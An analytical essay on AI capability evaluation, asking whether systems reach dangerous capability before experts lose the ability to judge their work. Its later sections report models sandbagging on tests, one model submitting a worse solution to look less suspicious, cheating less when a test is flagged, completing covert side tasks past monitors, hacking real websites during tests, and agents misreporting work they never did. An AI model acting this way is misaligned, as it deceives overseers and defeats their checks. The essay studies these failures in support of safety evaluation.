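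People's abilities are uneven too, so "human level" means a different level of difficulty for each skill. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), 30 participants averaged 70.0% across 13 tasks, compared with 51.5% for the best model. On one task the participants scored 93.3% and no model scored above 7.2%, but on another the participants scored only 23.3%.

### Research with and without a score

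For AI research, the most important unevenness may be between work that a program can score and work that it can't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but object that most attempts to measure progress toward it use tasks that are easy to verify.

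Their main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a further allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

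The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the flaws the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

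Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions set by scientists at US national laboratories, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

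Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *REE* (Xuan, 2026), they started with a working solution to each of 100 research problems and had up to 12 hours to raise its score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. They succeeded mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

Agents sometimes do poorly even on work that can be scored. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper. Agents are uneven even in more routine work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding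 tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The divide between verifiable and open-ended work is real but doesn't fully explain these results. It is also too early to say that the divide is growing. Showing that would take several rounds of the same open-ended test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

So far, this pattern supports the ordering claim. Systems are furthest ahead of people on tasks where a measurement can settle whether the work is good, and people can still make that measurement when they no longer understand the work. On tasks that only experts can judge, systems are mostly still worse than the experts. But developers want systems that can do open-ended research. If they succeed in training such systems, AI could surpass experts in skills that only experts can grade.

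### A model with five skills

A simple model makes the objection more precise. Suppose that a dangerous task requires five skills, and that a typical specialist scores 100 in each. A system can do the task if it scores at least 80 in all five. Experts can no longer judge its work in any skill where it scores above 130. (All these numbers are invented.)

| System | Scores | Average | Dangerous? | Skills beyond expert judgment |
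|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | Yes | None |
| Uneven | 150, 140, 140, 150, 60 | 128 | Not alone | Four |
| Uneven, after the last skill improves | 150, 140, 140, 150, 80 | 132 | Yes | Four |

The even system fits the ordering claim because it is dangerous while experts can still judge everything it does. The uneven system is not dangerous by itself, but all its skills except the weakest already exceed expert judgment. Its average of 128 is misleading on both counts, because it is above the danger threshold and just below the limit of what experts can judge.

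The order depends on the gap between a system's best and worst skills. The system reaches dangerous capability before it exceeds expert judgment only if its best skill is still at 130 or below when its worst reaches 80, so the gap can be at most 50 points then.

Suppose that every skill improves by 10 points a year. The uneven system's last skill will reach 80 in two years, and its best skills passed 130 two years ago. The system therefore passes the limit of judgment four years before it reaches the danger threshold, which is the reverse of the ordering claim.

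But a person could supply the missing skill. The danger then depends on the other four skills, and the weakest of those, at 140, passed 80 six years ago. With that person's help, the system became dangerous four years before its best skills exceeded expert judgment. So the ordering claim can hold when a system helps a capable person and fail when the same system acts alone.

People can often supply what today's models lack. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* notes that an agent may fail a test because of a CAPTCHA on a website, even though it could have done the task itself. Any accomplice could solve the CAPTCHA in seconds, so the low score might mislead an evaluator into thinking the agent was harmless. But in Active Site's trial, the beginners lacked laboratory technique, and the models couldn't reliably make up for that.

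The model also assumes that strong skills can't compensate for weak ones. If danger depended on the average score, the uneven system would already be dangerous. Many real tasks probably allow some compensation. A system that is very good at planning might find a procedure that requires less laboratory skill, and a system that misreads images might get the same information from text.

### Grading the outcome

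Experts may not need to judge each skill if they can judge the result. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, which someone could check by running the compiler without understanding any of its code. In the five-skill model, an evaluator could likewise give the uneven system the whole task and see whether it succeeds. The test would be the same whether four of the system's skills were at 140 or 240.

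Tests of whole tasks also avoid some of the distortions of standard tests. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that standard tests can make AI look either better or worse than it is in practice, because they favor tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. But long, realistic tests are usually few in number and often need people to intervene, so one result may depend heavily on how the evaluators set up the test.

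A successful outcome also shows only that the work passed the evaluators' checks. A compiler that can compile the Linux kernel could still mistranslate another program or contain a deliberate flaw that lets an attacker in. That possibility does little to weaken the evidence that a system can build a compiler, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to use the compiler.

Evaluators can't grade outcomes that are too harmful to produce, so they have to test the steps separately and work out what the results imply for the whole task. This is difficult even with perfect measurements. Suppose a system succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time. It completes all five 90% of the time if its failures always fall in the same attempts, but only 50% of the time if no attempt contains more than one failure. Evaluators who test the steps separately can't tell these cases apart, and they may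 also miss mistakes that the system makes only when passing results from one step to the next.

A harmless substitute for the whole task, like the virus in Active Site's trial, can narrow the range, but specialists have little to compare it with when the weapon is of a new kind. If some of the steps are also beyond their judgment, they can't test the whole task or grade its parts. Uneven capabilities are most dangerous in this situation, because no other method can make up for what the experts no longer understand.

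### Does the weakest skill buy time?

A system that can't do one essential part of a dangerous task can't do the task alone, however good it is at the rest. In the model, the uneven system is still two years from being able to do the whole task alone, and people could use that time to prepare safeguards.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes a similar argument about the pace of AI progress. It uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing behind the earlier point that slow experiments limit how much research can speed up. If AI does 80% of research work a hundred times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times as fast.

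That is far less than a hundredfold, but well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. AI would double the pace if it did just over half of the work a hundred times as fast. A weak skill can therefore delay the full automation of research for years without delaying a threshold based on pace.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, agents still failed at open-ended research in tests by Kirgis and colleagues. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. The company's researchers could supply the judgment that its agents lacked, much as an accomplice could solve a CAPTCHA.

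Weak skills can also improve quickly. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, people without special training beat every model for a long time. Its website gives an average of 83.7% for nine people and 81.9% for Claude Fable, but its makers have crossed out the statement that people do better than every model. Nine people are too few for an exact comparison, but the human lead has at least become very small, and it had seemed to show a basic weakness of language models.

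When the weakest skill catches up, the change may be abrupt. An even system that has just reached 80 in everything can barely do the dangerous task, so people might see clumsy attempts before competent ones. The uneven system would already score 140 or more in everything else when it crossed the threshold. People would have had more time beforehand, but they would get less warning from early failures and face a more capable system afterward.

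### A threshold for each skill

Developers could also set a threshold for each skill that a dangerous task requires. Experts are still good at judging the skill that holds a system back, because the system is worse at it than they are. If they can show that the fifth skill is well below 80, they can rule out the danger even if they can't grade the other four.

They could also begin their response before the system becomes dangerous. In the model, the weakest skill improves by 10 points a year, so an alert at 65 would give them 18 months. The response in the earlier example takes 13 months, so the safeguards would be ready in time. The ordering claim would still be false for this system, in the sense that the system exceeded expert judgment in most skills before it became dangerous.

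A low score on one skill shows that a system can't do a dangerous task only if the task requires that skill, so the developer needs to know which skills are required. The developer's list can be incomplete, as long as the system is bad at another skill that is essential. But if the system can do the task without its weakest skill, or a person can supply that skill, the low score gives false reassurance. Thresholds for misuse should therefore assume that the system's users have whatever skills are common among likely attackers.

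It also requires low scores to mean low ability, and often they don't. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on reworded questions from several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the GSM8K questions the median model failed in the original wording, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording. It also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had first answered correctly. A test that asks each question in only one way could therefore put a skill on the wrong side of a threshold, and a model that deliberately underperformed would make the error worse.

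Evaluators can't safely use human difficulty as a guide either. A person who fails beginner questions will usually fail expert ones too. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions. The people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. On topics the models hadn't learned, they did little better than guessing at every level, from beginner to expert. If difficulty for models doesn't follow the human order, a model's failure on simple laboratory questions is weaker evidence that it will fail on advanced ones.

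Per-skill thresholds are still better than a single average, which can hide both the skill whose absence keeps a system safe and the skills that experts can't judge. They work best when a system lacks several independent skills, since it is unlikely to acquire them all at once or find one person who has them all.

### The order in each domain

Uneven capabilities make the order depend on the task and on whether the system works alone, so it can hold in some cases and reverse in others, even within one domain.

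For help with known biological weapons, AI probably still reaches the danger threshold before it exceeds expert judgment. Specialists understand every step, and the person using the system does the physical work and observes the results. Models have so far failed to provide practical laboratory skill, which specialists can test directly by watching beginners work.

Uneven capabilities matter less in cyber offense because evaluators can let a system attempt the whole attack on an isolated network. The danger would be harder to test if it depended on something the network left out, such as deceiving a company's employees over several months.

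An AI system can double the pace of AI research while people choose its problems and correct its mistakes, so it may reach that threshold while it is still worse than they are at open-ended work. Replacing the whole research staff requires the system to be good at that work too. By then its engineering could be far beyond human judgment, although engineers could still measure how well its software ran. The greater risk is that soon after its judgment about which research is sound became good enough to replace people's, it would improve beyond what they could check.

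A reversal is most plausible for new biological weapons. A system might be able to design proteins that no specialist could assess while still being unable to plan the rest of the work a weapon requires, and evaluators couldn't test the finished weapon. If someone supplied the missing skills, the system could become dangerous at once, with no change in its test scores. Astra's low scores on OpenAI's prediction tests suggest that models had not reached that point by September 2026. But those tests measure individual skills, and a developer would also have to know what skills a well-funded team could add.

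## If the thresholds come first, is judging capability then enough?

Even if systems in all three domains cross the danger thresholds while experts can still grade their work, that alone would not make capability tests a sufficient basis for safety. A system might hide its abilities from competent graders, or people might have too little time to act on a correct result. People would also have to decide what to do about later, stronger systems, and judge whether a system that could do harm actually would.

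### What a system doesn't show

If a system holds back in a test, even an excellent grader will give it a low score and may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a borderline case from testing Claude Mythos Preview. In an AI research test, the model had several solutions that all scored unfairly well, and it submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. It was hiding an unfair advantage rather than a dangerous ability, but it still scored lower than it could have.

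*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators can catch models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two but also accused all three honest models, so it judged only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

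The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. But training on a single correct example of the test task restored every underperforming model to full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the investigators still couldn't tell the two kinds apart. This matters less for a danger threshold, because evaluators mainly need to know what a model can do, whatever the reason for its first score.

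The method requires a correct example of the skill being tested, because examples from other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model. They also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to respond to a password than in models that underperform without such training. If the thresholds do come first, that would help with finding examples, because experts who can still judge a dangerous skill can usually recognize a correct example of it, even if they need help producing one.

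Tests of conduct have a related problem when a system recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this recognition in its models' internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

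The effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a test that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the test measured agents' behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one test environment.

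Anthropic mainly guards against this by monitoring its models during real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. But real work seldom includes the extreme situations evaluators worry about most. Anthropic also suppresses a model's internal signs of test awareness to see whether its behavior changes. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted minor misbehavior the assessment had missed.

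Capability testing therefore depends partly on motivation, which was supposed to be harder to verify. A high score shows ability whatever the model's motives, but a low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying or if training has made it show what it can do. If a system hides a dangerous ability until experts can no longer judge its work, the threshold will still have come first, but that won't have helped experts detect the ability in time.

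Still, evaluators need to know only that a system did its best on a particular test, not that it has good motives in general, and they can look for evidence that it did. Anthropic, for example, argues that Mythos Preview's scores on tests of secretive behavior continue a plausible trend from earlier models, which a model would have trouble faking. But Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor on two other tests, which surprised the company. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model underperformed on purpose but cannot rule it out.

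### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic published system cards, which report a model's test results, for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Mythos 5 on June 9 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The average interval was 72 days. At that rate, Anthropic would release five more models during a 13-month response that began when one came out.

Release dates can also understate how fast models improve inside a company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August risk report covers a model that the company intends only for internal use and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Internal use is enough to create the danger in AI research.

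Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal "speed limit" to slow this process. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the limit among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a slower pace of AI progress generally. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Safety and security teams can use the model during Anthropic's wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

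How useful the wait is for measurement depends on the test:

| Work | Time it took | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 days? | Fits in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range | 15.4 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, if four people share the work | About 8 working days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory phase of Active Site's trial | 8 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
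| METR's assessment at Anthropic | More than 11 weeks | No | No | Probably |
| METR's review of the models Anthropic had on July 15, until publication | 113 days | No | No | No |

Fourteen days is enough for many tests that a computer can score, but not for a careful study of how people use a model. Even 60 days would leave almost no time to recruit participants for a laboratory trial or analyze the results.

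The wait could also postpone J, the date on which experts can no longer grade systems' work. In the earlier example with progress at three times its old pace, a 13-month response finished five months too late. Suppose three generations of models separate the danger threshold from the limit of expert judgment. A 60-day wait for each generation would postpone J by at most 180 days, or about six months, so the response could finish about a month before J. Three 14-day waits would postpone J by at most six weeks, and the response would still be more than three months late. These delays are upper limits because a company can keep using its older models to improve the next one during the wait.

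The wait does little to prevent misuse, because a company can still sell the new model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately addressed misuse by pausing the general release of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards.

People also need time to check that safeguards work after a developer turns them on. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that in August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in an automated filter relevant to known chemical and biological weapons. A developer that considers its response complete once the safeguards are on may therefore underestimate L, the time needed to measure and respond, by many months.

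The best answer to the shortage of time is that developers and governments can change the pace of AI progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. Amodei's November essay goes further. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If the thresholds do come first, such a rule could take effect while experts can still tell whether a model has reached them.

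Competition makes it hard for one company to wait alone. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits 90 days could lose most of its lead. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests it will accept some disadvantage. But a legal requirement would let companies wait without falling behind domestic rivals.

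### When "it can't" stops being true

After a model crosses one threshold, there are still higher ones to watch for. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for new weapons. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

Two months later Anthropic had to make the same judgment about Mythos 5.2. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, but graders have never given any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its mind. He doubts that these tests would catch a sudden improvement in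 advance.

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to do the dangerous thing, and needs a different argument. Anthropic's reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work show this change happening in about a year. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on the model being unreliable and weak at deception on complex tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 still claimed that the model was unable to undermine the tests of its conduct. By April, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be capable of every task required for the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was considering, if it had enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore mostly stopped relying on general limits to the model's abilities.

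This left only the narrower claim that the model could not do these things reliably and in secret. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time even when it reasoned at length. Earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time under those conditions. At 3.8%, a model would fail about 25 times for every success, and some failures would probably alert people.

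This argument is reasonable for now, but it is another argument from inability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case by claiming that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It lists as limitations that the models may be better at this than the company believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert action were false. A model that is good at hiding its abilities might also hide that ability, so the sandbagging problem returns.

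Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 1% and 5%, making the overall risk 0.05%. If a later model is ten times as likely to get past the same safeguards, the risk stays the same only if the model is a tenth as likely to try. As models become more capable, the developer must therefore strengthen the safeguards or find better evidence about the models' motives.

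People can test safeguards by attacking them, without knowing a system's motives. AISI measures how long its staff take to find a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a case where this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still get around the protections of every system it tested.

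This works well for misuse, because skilled people can play the part of malicious ones. It works less well when the system itself is the attacker. A fair test then requires an attacker as capable as the system, and people may not be able to play that part once the system surpasses them. They could have the system or a similar one play it instead, but they would have to know that it was really trying.

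The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, says safety increasingly depends on oversight. This oversight consists of checking models for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Much of this work examines what systems do and why, which evaluators cannot learn from a capability score.

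### Misuse and a system's own aims

When a person misuses a system, the motive comes from the person. Some people want to cause mass harm, and developers cannot test all of them, so they reasonably assume that someone will try. The main uncertainty is then how much the system would help, and uplift studies and other capability tests measure that.

Access and safeguards matter too. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so they have the same capability score, but their risks of misuse differ. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives only approved organizations access to Mythos. But people can test safeguards and control access without verifying the model's motives, so they can avoid most of that problem when dealing with misuse.

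Judging capability is not enough when a system might act on its own aims. Two systems with the same abilities could behave very differently, and a capability test would not distinguish them. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable system gets harder work and less supervision, so its rare failures can do more damage.

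Evidence about conduct can also change the assessment even if capability scores don't change. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz describes tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. If such behavior occurs about once in 47,000 runs, the chance that it appears in an audit of 1,000 runs is only about 2%.

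These incidents don't establish that the models had harmful aims. Anthropic notes in its research on alignment audits that a model that goes along with a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and continued anyway. The two explanations call for different remedies, and an observer might not be able to tell from the result which one is correct.

Audits can also miss bad behavior that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In Anthropic's last such exercise before Mythos Preview, its alignment audit failed to detect a model trained to introduce flaws into code under particular conditions. The company's monitoring did catch the behavior, and its audits had found the misaligned models in earlier exercises, so these methods are still useful.

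How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of models have dangerous aims and that harmless ones pass 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.4%. If they recognize the audit and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 1.9%. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines these assessments much more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

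A developer who can show that a system is unable to cause serious harm doesn't need to determine the system's aims, because capability limits what it can do whatever those aims are. Once the system crosses the danger threshold, the developer can no longer rely on that argument, and the claim that the thresholds come first doesn't provide another.

### What the ordering claim would secure

If the ordering claim is true, the verification asymmetry would help most against misuse. Experts could confirm a dangerous ability, help draw out one that a system was hiding, and tell developers which systems needed stronger safeguards. If people also had enough time, they could prevent much of the harm without learning anything about the system's motives.

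For systems acting on their own aims, the claim would mainly help developers recognize when they could no longer argue that a system is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. Developers could use the time before J to build safeguards that don't depend on the system having good motives, and to test methods for studying motives on systems whose work experts still understand. They might also decide not to train a stronger system until those methods improved. Motives would still be harder to verify than capabilities, and low capability scores would be trustworthy only to the extent that people could show the system had tried.
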